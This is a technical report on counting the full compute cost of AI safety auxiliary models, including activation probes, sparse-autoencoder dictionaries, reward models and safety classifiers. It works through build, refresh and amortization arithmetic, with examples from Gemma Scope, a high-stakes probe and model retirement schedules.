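# Counting the full compute cost of AI safety methods that rely on separately trained probes, dictionaries, reward models and classifiers

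## The auxiliary models and where their costs arise

Many methods for making a language model safer, or for monitoring it, need a second trained object. Some developers train a small classifier to read the model's internal state and flag dangerous requests. Others put a separate classifier between the user and the model, or train a model to score answers and use the scores to shape the language model's behaviour. In this report, the second object is called the auxiliary model, and the language model it is used to train, monitor or interpret is called the protected model. Running an auxiliary model takes compute on every request, and papers usually report how much. Building it, testing it and rebuilding it after the protected model changes also take compute, but papers report much less about this.

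*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a chatbot giving medical or investment advice. The monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, the internal vectors a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). It reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The probe did about as well as separate language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters reading the same conversations, and the abstract reports computational savings of six orders of magnitude. According to the appendix, this figure assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user, so obtaining its activations takes no extra compute. The figure also covers only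 inference, which leaves out the compute used to train the probe and the fine-tuned models it was compared with.

Building the probe required generating training data, extracting activations, tuning and testing. GPT-4o wrote pairs of high- and low-stakes situations, then about 8,000 messages that people might send in them. In early attempts, telltale words gave away the label, so the team split the generation into stages and filtered the output, partly with a word-count classifier that caught such samples. The team ran Llama-3.3-70B over the text on two Nvidia H100 GPUs and kept the resulting activations in rented cloud storage. They compared layers and chose layer 31 of 80, then tried six ways of combining token scores, tuning the settings of each. For testing, they gathered six outside datasets, had GPT-4o label them, checked subsets of the labels by hand and wrote roughly 100 tricky prompts.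 Compute for the whole project cost about $7,000. That total excludes people's time, but it includes the competing monitors, failed experiments and debugging, so it overstates the compute cost of the probe itself.

None of this makes the six orders of magnitude wrong. It's the price of one particular thing.

### Four kinds of auxiliary model

The simplest probe averages one layer's activations over all the tokens in a conversation, takes the dot product of that average with a learned vector, and converts the result into a probability. On Llama-3.3-70B the learned vector has 8,192 entries. The attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues used for most of their experiments has a second vector of the same length, which determines how much weight each token gets. Developers train a probe on the activations that the protected model produces for labelled text, so the learned vector is specific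 to the coordinates of one layer in one model. Another model's layers may have a different width, and even if the width is the same, there is no reason to expect the coordinates to match.

A dictionary reads activations too, but its training needs no labels. The usual form is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a few active features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature matches something a person can recognise. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

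$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $f(x)$ lists the strength of every feature. That list is much longer than $x$, but the function $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_0$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features. (A transcoder is similar, but it takes a sub-layer's input and reconstructs its output.) *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes dictionaries as independent modules that researchers fit layer by layer to a frozen language model. A dictionary is therefore tied to its model and layer at least as closely as a probe is, and covering a whole model means training many of them. *Gemma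 Scope* needed more than 400 dictionaries to cover the layers and sub-layers of two Google models and a few layers of a third.

A reward model takes the text of a prompt and a finished answer and returns a score $r$. It is usually trained on comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers to a prompt $x$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ is the worse one and $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. This pushes the better answer's score above the other's. Because the score depends only on text, a reward model can in principle score the answers of any language model. It is still tied to the protected model's output distribution, the range of answers that model tends to give, because developers usually collect comparisons between answers from that model or its predecessors, and scores become less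 trustworthy on answers unlike those. If developers use the reward model only to train the protected model, running it takes compute during that training but not when users send requests. If they sample several answers to each request and return the one with the highest score, the reward model runs on live traffic.

An external classifier judges the text going into or out of the protected model. One common recipe, which McKenzie and colleagues used for their fine-tuned baselines, replaces the output layer of an existing language model with a classification head and trains the whole model on labelled examples. Of the four kinds of auxiliary model, the external classifier is the least tied to the protected model, since it depends only on the text and the threat. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) applied Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a ready-made safety classifier, to responses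 from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with no further training. It ranked a harmful response above a harmless one 99.6% of the time, against 98.2% for the best of four probes trained for the task. Both models come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the classifier may do less well on responses from an unrelated model. A developer can also skip training by prompting a general-purpose language model for a verdict, in which case someone else has already spent most of the compute needed to build the classifier.

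### Estimating the compute

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the rules of thumb that most later work relies on. When a model with $N$ parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so inference costs about $2N$ FLOPs per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much again. For $D$ training tokens:

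$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2N \text{ per token}$$

*LLMCarbon* (2023), a method for estimating the carbon footprint of language models, uses the same pair.

For example, nearly all the compute needed to build the high-stakes probe once goes to running the model it protects. Suppose the probe's 8,000 training messages average 100 tokens each, or 800,000 tokens in all. The attention probe has 16,384 parameters, and the training schedule allowed up to 200 passes over the data, so fitting it takes at most $6 \times 16{,}384 \times 800{,}000 \times 200$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs. Producing the activations takes one pass of the protected 70-billion-parameter model over the same text, which is $2 \times 70 \times 10^{9} \times 800{,}000$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, some 7,000 times as much.

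A fine-tuned classifier of 8 billion parameters, by comparison, needs about $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs for one pass over the messages. Its best version took three to five passes, or 1.2 to $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. On this rough count, the two monitors take about the same compute to train once the data exist. The million-fold gap appears only in use, where the classifier uses $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per token and the probe, by the paper's formula, about 16,000. Both training totals are also small in absolute terms, since Llama-3.3-70B uses as much compute on 800,000 tokens of ordinary traffic.

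The two rules leave out the part of attention whose computation grows with the length of the text, and the time that hardware spends moving data rather than calculating. Neither matters much for short conversations. But for Llama-3.3-70B, the architecture implies that the missing attention term equals $2N$ at around 107,000 tokens of context. Data movement can have a larger effect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes monitoring Google's main language model, reports that the cost of training a probe rose 22-fold on long prompts because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Some architectures also need an adjusted $N$. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), another study of emissions, counts only the active parameters in mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights on each token. It also makes a partial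 allowance for weights that stay frozen during fine-tuning but are still used in the forward pass.

### The cost lines

Build cost is everything a developer spends before first using the auxiliary model. Running cost is the extra compute for each token or request after that. Refresh cost is the cost of refitting and rechecking the auxiliary model after the protected model, its traffic or the threats change. Seven items account for most of the spending.

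| Cost line | Where it falls | What it consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled or synthetic data | Build | Labour of experts and annotators; fees or compute for generated text |
| Activation collection and storage | Build | Compute for the protected model's passes; money for disks |
| Training | Build | Compute |
| Discarded runs and sweeps | Build | Compute; researchers' time |
| Testing | Build, then again at every refresh | Labour for labels and trial attacks; compute |
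| Serving | Running, after one-off engineering that counts as build | Compute on every request; engineers' time |
| Refresh | Refresh | Some of each line above, over again |

How much data a probe needs depends on what it has to detect. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that 80 generated conversations brought probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies close to their best scores, whereas probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed several times as many. No probe in that study trained on more than 590 generated conversations, but the evaluation sets for the three concepts held 6,462, and people checked 30–40% of the labels by hand for two of the concepts. In Kramár and colleagues' work, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts and the harmless requests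 that resemble them. The larger part of the work of building a probe may well be human time, which FLOP counts do not measure.

Dictionaries lean the other way. They need no labels to train, but Lieberum and colleagues fed each of theirs between 4 and 16 billion tokens' worth of activations. Eight billion tokens from a single site in a single layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fill about 100 tebibytes of disk. Even so, they calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. The saving exists only because of sweeps: had they known the right settings in advance, they could have produced the activations on the fly and stored nothing. (Reward models and external classifiers skip this line, although gathering comparisons for a reward model usually means sampling answers from the protected model.)

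Papers can easily leave out discarded runs, since the finished model shows no trace of them. Kramár and colleagues are unusually open about theirs. They trained each of their main probe designs from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also ran an automated search through about 2,500 candidate designs. Taking the best of 100 starts instead of a typical one lowered their weighted test error by a median of only 0.003. The choice of design mattered far more, since a typical run of the plainest probe had an error of 0.064, compared with 0.025 for a typical run of the best design. A cost statement that listed only the winning run would omit the compute spent comparing designs, which led to most of the improvement.

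The assumption that activations are free can fail when a model is served in production. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, points out that the existing tools for reading activations come from offline research and don't run inside production serving engines, so someone has to write the code to connect them. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that needs only one dot product per check if the serving software exposes the activations, but an extra pass over the whole conversation so far if it doesn't.

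*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the protected model frequently puts probes out of alignment with it, and that this failure can be detected only by measuring again. A developer who updates the model often should therefore expect to spend compute repeating at least part of the testing, even for probes that turn out not to need refreshing.

### Two questions about cost

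Someone who already has a working probe and is deciding whether to run it on another million requests needs to know only the running cost, because the money for building it has already been spent. A developer who has no monitor yet and is choosing between a probe, an external classifier and a prompted language model also needs to know the cost of setting up each method, as does a small laboratory working out which it can afford.

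Problems arise when a figure computed for the first purpose is used for the second. McKenzie and colleagues state their exclusion openly and also apply it to the fine-tuned classifiers, which is reasonably fair, especially since the estimate above puts the training compute for the two methods close together. The exclusion favors the probe more in the comparison with prompted models, for which the team chose among four prompt templates but did no training.

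The Chinchilla scaling laws, which are formulas for dividing a language model's training budget between model size and data, leave out the cost of inference. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added it and found that developers expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the original formulas advise. For auxiliary models, the omitted cost is usually that of building them. This cost can be counted, as *TRACES* (2026) shows for a classifier outside safety that saves compute by stopping a model's reasoning early. The paper's cost analysis includes annotation and the inference needed to produce training examples, and in one configuration the savings cover the full cost by the time the model has generated 100,000 tokens.

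## The arithmetic of spreading a build cost

Amortization means spreading a one-off cost over everything that benefits from it. For an auxiliary model, the natural unit is usually the token. Let $B$ be the build cost, $F$ the cost of one refresh, $n$ the number of refreshes, $r$ the running cost per token, and $T$ the number of tokens the auxiliary model processes before it goes out of use. The full cost per token is then

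$$c = r + \frac{B + nF}{T}$$

The costs can be in FLOPs or money, as long as they all use the same unit. Dividing FLOPs by $2N$, the protected model's compute per token, converts them to forward passes, which are easier to picture.

A developer choosing a method often has an alternative that costs nothing to build, such as prompting an existing language model for a verdict. If the alternative has a higher running cost, $r'$, the method with a build cost becomes cheaper once the traffic passes the break-even volume:

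$$T^* = \frac{B + nF}{r' - r}$$

If $r'$ is no higher than $r$, no volume is large enough.

Counted in FLOPs, the high-stakes probe that McKenzie and colleagues built breaks even early. One clean build takes about $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, on the rough estimate in the previous section, and a prompted model of 8 billion parameters uses $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ per token. The break-even volume $T^*$ is therefore about 7 million tokens, or 700 million if tuning and testing multiplied the build compute by a hundred. Counted in money, the break-even volume is 70 billion tokens, because the whole project used about $7,000 of compute and the prompted model costs ten cents per million tokens (an assumed price). Much of the gap exists because the $7,000 covered more than the probe. A developer's actual build cost probably lies somewhere between the two estimates.

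Refreshes complicate the formula because they tend to come with time rather than with traffic. Suppose the auxiliary model processes $v$ tokens a month for $L$ months and needs a refresh every $m$ months. Then $T = vL$, $n$ is roughly $L/m$, and

$$c \approx r + \frac{B}{vL} + \frac{F}{vm}$$

Using the method for longer shrinks the second term but not the third. If $r + F/(vm)$ is above $r'$, the method won't break even however long it is used.

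Sharing helps, though how much depends on what people share. When several organisations use the same auxiliary model on the same protected model, $T$ is simply their combined traffic. When one team covers $K$ different protected models, only part of the build cost carries over. Call that part $B_s$ and the part that each model needs afresh $B_m$:

$$c = r + \frac{B_s/K + B_m + nF}{T}$$

For a probe, $B_s$ includes the labelled messages and the trick prompts, which may have cost more than everything else. For a dictionary, almost all of the cost is $B_m$, because the compute is used to fit one model's activations.

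Research on distillation, in which a small "student" language model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", has the closest formal parallel. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the compute as

$$C \approx 3f_S D_S + f_T(\delta_1 D_S + 3\delta_2 D_T)$$

where $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the costs of a forward pass per token for the student and the teacher, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The two $\delta$ terms work as switches. Setting $\delta_1$ to 1 counts the cost of running the teacher to produce targets for the student, and setting $\delta_2$ to 1 counts the cost of training the teacher in the first place. With both at zero, which they call the "fully amortized teacher", distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute level that rises with the student's size. With $\delta_2$ at 1 and a single student, ordinary training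 always produces the better student for the same total compute. The method is identical in the two cases, and only the accounting differs. (Setting $\delta_2$ to $1/K$ would share the teacher among $K$ students.)

### A worked example

A cross-layer transcoder is a dictionary in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps reconstruct the sub-layer outputs at that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a transcoder with 2 million features on a billion tokens takes $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs for Google's 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

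A forward pass of that model costs $2 \times 2.6 \times 10^9$, or $5.2 \times 10^9$, FLOPs per token. The training run therefore uses as much compute as the protected model does on 73 billion tokens of ordinary traffic. Over $10^{12}$ tokens, the build cost adds $3.8 \times 10^8$ FLOPs to each, about 7% of a forward pass. Over $10^9$ tokens it adds 73 forward passes to each. Collecting the activations hardly changes this, since one pass of the protected model over the training tokens comes to about 1.4% of the total. (For the high-stakes probe, it was nearly the entire cost.)

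The compute needed to run the dictionary depends on what the developer does with it. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as a forward pass of the dictionary alone, so one dense forward pass takes around $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs per token, equal to 24 forward passes of the model the dictionary is supposed to explain. The decoder uses most of this compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it is larger than the encoder by a factor of roughly half the number of layers, or 13 for a model with 26 layers.

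A monitor that only detects which features are active can skip the decoder, but it still has to calculate every row of the encoder, which takes about 1.7 forward passes of compute. A monitor that tracks a fixed list of 1,000 features can also skip nearly all of the encoder, because each feature's strength depends only on its own row.

| What the developer computes | Running cost alone | With build cost, over $10^9$ tokens | With build cost, over $10^{12}$ tokens |
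|---|---|---|---|
| All features and the reconstruction | 24 | 97 | 24 |
| All features, no reconstruction | 1.7 | 75 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 chosen features | 0.001 | 73 | 0.074 |

*Forward passes of the protected model per token.*

At a trillion tokens, reporting only the compute needed to run the method is harmless for the first two uses, but for the 1,000-feature monitor it omits almost 99% of the total. That omission may not matter, because the total is still only about 7% of the compute the developer uses to serve the model. Leaving out the compute used to build a method therefore distorts the ratio most for methods that take the least compute to run, which are also the ones whose papers report the most striking ratios.

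### The case for quoting running cost alone

A developer who already has the dictionary has already spent the $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, so all that matters now is whether $r$ is lower than $r'$. The same is true for someone who downloads a published dictionary, except that somebody else spent the FLOPs. If ten teams download it and each adds the full build compute to its own figures, the published total will include one training run ten times.

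The 2021 paper *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* compares searching for a better network design to optimising an LED bulb by simulation on a supercomputer. Adding all the simulation's emissions to the footprint of every bulb would be a mistake.

Google reported processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025. Spread over one month of such traffic, the transcoder's training run would add less than 0.01% of a forward pass per token. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objects that the number mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real usage. Computing effort is the better measure for amortization, though, because a monitor has to read every token, useful or not. A more serious problem is that Google's count combines all its AI products and interfaces, while a dictionary normally serves one model.

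The sunk-cost argument doesn't apply to refreshes, because the compute for them hasn't been spent yet. A developer who replaces the protected model every year and wants the same coverage each time needs a new build every year, so for planning purposes the build cost is a recurring cost.

The claim about volume holds for a monitor on a busy service but is weaker for research tools. Ameisen and colleagues built their transcoders for research, and they describe the up-front compute as amortized over their "application to circuit discovery", meaning the tracing of how a model reaches particular answers. If researchers trace 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, the build compute is spread over a million tokens and comes to 73,000 forward passes per token. The research may still be worth the compute, but tokens are the wrong unit for it, and compute per prompt traced or per finding would be more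 informative.

Another premise is that the activations already exist, as they do on live traffic. It fails when the developer trains a new probe to search last year's conversations for a new threat and the logs hold only text. The developer then has to run the text through the protected model again, which for the high-stakes probe means running Llama-3.3-70B as far as layer 31 of 80. That takes about $5.5 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per token, more than three times what a classifier of 8 billion parameters would use on the same logs, whereas on live traffic the probe uses about a million times less compute than the classifier. Saving the activations would avoid the rerun, but at two bytes per entry a single layer fills 16 kilobytes per token, or 16 petabytes for a trillion tokens.

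### How long a model lasts

A probe or dictionary depends on the activations of the model it protects, so that model's retirement sets an upper limit on $L$ unless the probe or dictionary transfers to the successor.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as of early December 2026, gives retirement dates for models whose names include a date. The Opus and Sonnet models dated 2025 have retirement dates 12 to 15 months after the date in their names. Older models lasted longer, about 22 months for Claude 3 Opus and 25 for the small Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's schedule is similar. GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, after 21 months. GPT-4o will have lasted 32 months. Specialised variants are shut down much sooner. GPT-5.2 Chat lasted eight months and GPT-5.3 Chat five, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, which lists release and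 shutdown dates.

Developers release new models far more often than they retire old ones. For its current models, Anthropic gives only an earliest retirement date, which appears to fall exactly a year after release. If so, it released five Opus models between 5 February and 22 September 2026, about one every eight weeks. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 in March to GPT-6.2 in November in five steps, averaging seven weeks each. A model can therefore remain available for a year after most users have moved to a newer one.

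Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, did a version of this calculation for GPT-5. They counted its life as the four months before GPT-5.2 replaced it as OpenAI's flagship. They estimate that OpenAI's products earned about $2 billion after inference costs in that time, while the company had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before launch. GPT-5 was not the flagship long enough to recover that spending. An auxiliary model that depends on the same flagship has the same few months of heavy traffic over which to spread its build cost.

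A probe or dictionary on a commercial model seems likely to stay useful for a year or a little more as a central estimate, with 6 and 24 months as reasonable low and high cases. The comparison here assumes that the 1,000-feature monitor from the worked example processes 10 billion tokens a month, and that the alternative is to prompt a second model of the same size, at one forward pass per token.

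| Life of the protected model | No refreshes | A refresh every two months at 10% of the build cost | A full rebuild every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.22 | 1.46 | 3.65 |
| 12 months | 0.61 | 0.91 | 3.65 |
| 24 months | 0.30 | 0.64 | 3.65 |

*Build and refresh cost in forward passes per token, at 10 billion tokens a month.*

With no refreshes, the dictionary uses more compute than the prompted model over 6 months and much less over 24. They break even a little after seven months. If an update forces a complete rebuild every two months, the dictionary uses more compute however long it stays in service, because each rebuild is spread over only 20 billion tokens. The build compute per token falls as traffic rises, so at a trillion tokens a month even rebuilding every two months would add under 4% of a forward pass per token. For a service that large, the running compute alone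 is a decent estimate of the total.

Steady traffic is a generous assumption. If usage starts at 10 billion tokens a month and halves every two months as people move to newer models, the total over the model's entire life is only about 29 billion tokens. The build cost then never falls below 2.5 forward passes per token, however long the developer keeps the model available.

This applies much less to two groups. Open-weight models such as Gemma have no shutdown date, so a dictionary for one of them stays useful as long as people use the model. External classifiers read text, so they can remain in use after the models they protect are shut down. OpenAI's omni-moderation classifier, released in September 2024, was still active in late November 2026, by which time OpenAI had shut down several chat and reasoning models released after it. Its predecessor lasted more than three years. A classifier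 may use far more compute per token than a probe, but its developer can spread the build cost over several generations of protected models.

### One dictionary, several uses

A laboratory might use a single dictionary to study how a model works, audit it before release and monitor it afterwards. Suppose research uses $10^7$ tokens, the audit $10^9$ and monitoring $10^{12}$.

One reasonable rule is to divide the build cost evenly across all tokens. Each token is then assigned 7% of a forward pass, and monitoring accounts for nearly all of the total. Another rule is to assign a third of the build cost to each of the three activities, because each needed the whole dictionary. Monitoring is then assigned 2.4% of a forward pass per token, and the audit is assigned 24 forward passes per token. If the auditors could have prompted a larger model instead, using 10 forward passes per token, the dictionary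 looks efficient under the first rule and wasteful under the second.

The incremental view assigns all of the build compute to the research team, which would have built the dictionary anyway, and none to the other two uses. This is the sunk-cost argument again, and it's correct for a team that uses a dictionary someone else has already built. But if all three teams plan to use a dictionary built by another team, none of their budgets will include the compute to build it.

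For the decision to build, the laboratory can avoid allocation altogether. It should add up what the dictionary saves in each use $j$ and check whether

$$\sum_j T_j(r'_j - r_j) > B + nF$$

In the example, the running compute is small enough to ignore. The audit saves about $5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, well short of the compute needed to build the dictionary. Monitoring saves about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs compared with a prompted model of the same size, which is enough on its own to justify building the dictionary. Once it exists, the auditors should use it too. Allocation still matters when a paper reports the compute for one use to outsiders, and the paper should then state its allocation rule along with the number. Sevilla and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5 and found "no conceptually clean way" to assign it a share of OpenAI's research spending. For instance, they had to decide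 whether to count work on earlier reasoning models and how to treat failed experiments.

### Precedents from other machine learning

Architecture search, the automated search for better network designs, is the most favourable precedent for amortization. Google's search for a design called the Evolved Transformer emitted 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Using the design to train a single chatbot, Meena, then saved about 48 tonnes, 15 times what the search had emitted. An earlier outside estimate of the search's emissions was 88 times too high because it assumed that Google had run the search on full-size tasks, when it had used smaller proxy tasks. Some press reports then presented the inflated figure as the emissions from training one model. Guessing a build cost can evidently lead to errors as large as those from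 leaving it out.

The same paper says the full cost of developing a model is "rarely, if ever, reported". It cites one project in which exploration cost about as much as the final training run. If the same were true of the transcoder, the 7% in the worked example would become 15%.

The compute used to build learned optimizers was harder to justify. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, and a learned one is itself a small neural network. An early example, in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), took around 5,000 CPU-years to train, and the paper advised readers to weigh that against the potential savings. *VeLO* (2022) used much more compute, occupying thousands of accelerators for over a month. Its main claim was a speed-up of at least four times over Adam, the standard hand-designed optimizer, on half the tasks in its test suite. The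 paper disclosed the compute used to train the optimizer, but the speed-up figure does not include it.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, asked whether VeLO's savings justified training it for 4,000 months of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. They argue that amortization depends on new tasks, since training the optimizer has already produced good solutions to the old ones. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, at their default settings, on four standard workloads. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on one of the four, and on image classification its training loss was more than twice that of the best rival. It also needed tuning, because users must tell it in advance how many steps to expect, and the better setting differed between workloads. Four workloads are a small sample, but they show where the amortization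 argument is fragile. As $r' - r$ approaches zero, the break-even volume grows without limit, so even a large user base may not reach it.

A later paper, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), puts VeLO's training at about ten times the compute used for GPT-3 and reports that VeLO failed to generalise to tasks above 600 million parameters. The paper's own optimizer took only 4.5 GPU-hours to train and worked on a language model of 1.3 billion parameters. Part of the saving came from not learning the step size, which users now have to choose; the evaluations tried seven values per task. This moves some of the compute from building the optimizer to using it. AdamW, the variant of Adam used for comparison, needs the same tuning, so the comparison is fair. However, the 4.5 GPU-hours cover one successful training run and leave out the experiments that led to the design.

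*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) counts the preparatory step in the compute budget. Data selection means fine-tuning a model on only the most useful examples, which first requires scoring all of them. Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models and found that, with both steps counted, the most powerful selection methods were almost never the best use of compute. One of these methods scores examples by their gradients, which takes about three forward passes per example. Training on an example takes about the same, so if the scoring model is as large as the model being trained, selecting the data takes as much compute as training on all of it. Yin and Rush estimate that gradient scoring is worthwhile only when the trained model is about ten times larger than the scoring model, and that a less compute-intensive method based on the model's prediction error needs a ratio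 of five. They also recommend the compute-intensive methods for developers who will train repeatedly for different tasks on the same underlying model and can therefore reuse the scoring work.

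## What developers have said about build costs

Google's Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, has one of the fullest public records of compute use of any auxiliary model. Google trained most of its 400-odd dictionaries in several versions with different numbers of active features, for a total of over 2,000. In the technical paper, Lieberum and colleagues put the compute at over 20% of that used to train GPT-3. In the blog post announcing the release, they put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models the dictionaries mainly cover.

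These are the same quantity. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion. By the $6ND$ rule,

$$0.20 \times 6 \times (175\times10^{9}) \times (300\times10^{9}) \approx 6.3\times10^{22}$$

$$0.15 \times 6 \times (9\times10^{9}) \times (8\times10^{12}) \approx 6.5\times10^{22}$$

Both come to about $6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs. The smaller model needed more compute to train, because it saw so much more text.

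Google trained Gemma 2 9B to imitate the predictions of a larger model, and the denominator of the 15% figure leaves out the compute for producing those predictions. If the larger model had 27 billion parameters, running it over 8 trillion tokens would have taken as much compute as training the smaller one, and counting it would lower the share to about 7.5%. Adding this compute to the denominator applies the $\delta_1$ switch from the distillation formula.

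The paper also lists the size and token count of every dictionary, which allows a rough check of what the total covers. Training one version of each takes about $1.2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs. With between four and five versions of each, the released dictionaries account for about $5\times10^{22}$. Running the Gemma models over the text adds only a percent or two if all the dictionaries share the same passes. That leaves little of the total for sweeps and failed runs. Either Google had few of them or the published figure omits most of them, although "over 20%" is only a lower bound.

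### Storing the activations

Storing 3,584 four-byte numbers for each of 8 billion tokens takes about 100 tebibytes for a single site and layer of Gemma 2 9B. All the sites and layers of the two main models take about 17 pebibytes. Longer runs, some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model and a reserve bring the total to about 20 pebibytes.

Google stored the activations because regenerating them would have meant running the language model again. Training one dictionary of 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens takes about $4.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, or roughly a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips at the speed that Lieberum and colleagues report. One pass of the 9-billion-parameter model over the same text takes three times as much compute. If Google had run a separate pass for each of that model's dictionaries, even stopping at the relevant layer, the passes would have used about as much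 compute as the whole project. Storing the activations also let Google retrain a dictionary without rerunning the model, and let several training jobs share one stream of data.

Lieberum and colleagues expected storing activations to be cheaper in general than regenerating them, but that probably depends on having Google's disks. At assumed rental prices of $2.50 an hour for an H100 and $20 a month for a terabyte of storage, the extra pass to regenerate the activations costs about $200, while storing 100 tebibytes costs about $2,200 a month. A team renting its hardware would spend less by regenerating the activations unless it needed them more than ten times a month.

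### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025 Google released a successor covering all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much as before, and over a trillion trained parameters. Neither number measures compute. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists the dictionaries by layer, width and sparsity but gives no compute total, token counts or hardware hours.

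Nobody outside Google can apply the $6ND$ rule without the token counts. If each dictionary trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, as in the first release, a trillion parameters would have taken between $2.4\times10^{22}$ and $9.6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs. The parameter count is also uncertain, because the listed layers and widths imply about 3.5 trillion parameters, not counting the dictionaries for chat models, which Google fine-tuned from the others. The announced trillion may be a loose lower bound, or it may leave some dictionaries out. With 3.5 trillion parameters, the upper estimate rises to $3.4\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, so the suite could have taken anywhere from less than half to more than five times the compute of the first Gemma Scope.

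The compute for dictionaries that span several layers is also uncertain. With ordinary software, it grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues describe a version that skips inactive features, which makes compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the paper is inconsistent about which released dictionaries used it. They also started the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones, so it is hard to say how much compute either kind would need alone. Readers therefore can't work out the compute for one dictionary, the suite's compute as a share of Gemma 3's pretraining compute, or whether dictionaries needed less compute in the second release than in the first.

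### One transcoder and a full suite

The cross-layer transcoder in the worked example, with 2 million features for the smallest Gemma 2 model, would take about 210 H100-hours to train. Ameisen and colleagues also estimate that a transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion training tokens, would take $6.9\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, or 3,844 H100-hours. Both estimates are forecasts for a single successful run, and the hours assume chips reach 50% of their peak speed. The second run needs 18 times the compute because it has 2.5 times as many features, three times as many tokens, longer activation vectors and more layers for each feature to write to.

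| What the compute covers | FLOPs | Share of the protected model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| One transcoder, Gemma 2 2B | $3.8\times10^{20}$ | 1.2% |
| One transcoder, Gemma 2 9B | $6.9\times10^{21}$ | 1.6% |
| Released Gemma Scope dictionaries, Gemma 2 2B | about $1.3\times10^{22}$ | about 40% |
| Released Gemma Scope dictionaries, Gemma 2 9B | about $3.9\times10^{22}$ | about 9% |

*Pretraining compute by the $6ND$ rule, without distillation. The Gemma Scope rows use the estimate above.*

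Much of the gap between one transcoder and a suite comes from training multiple versions of each dictionary. One version of each Gemma Scope dictionary for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 2% of pretraining compute, close to the single transcoder's 1.6%. The smaller model's share is 40% partly because Google pretrained that model on 2 trillion tokens, a quarter as many as the larger one, but trained dictionaries for both on similar amounts of text. The share therefore depends as much on how long a developer trained the language model as on the dictionaries, and a figure for one model is not a reliable estimate for another.

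### How sharing changes a reported cost

Developers can also train a dictionary end to end, which means putting each reconstruction back into the language model and penalising any change in the model's predictions. This produces better reconstructions, but the language model has to run at every training step.

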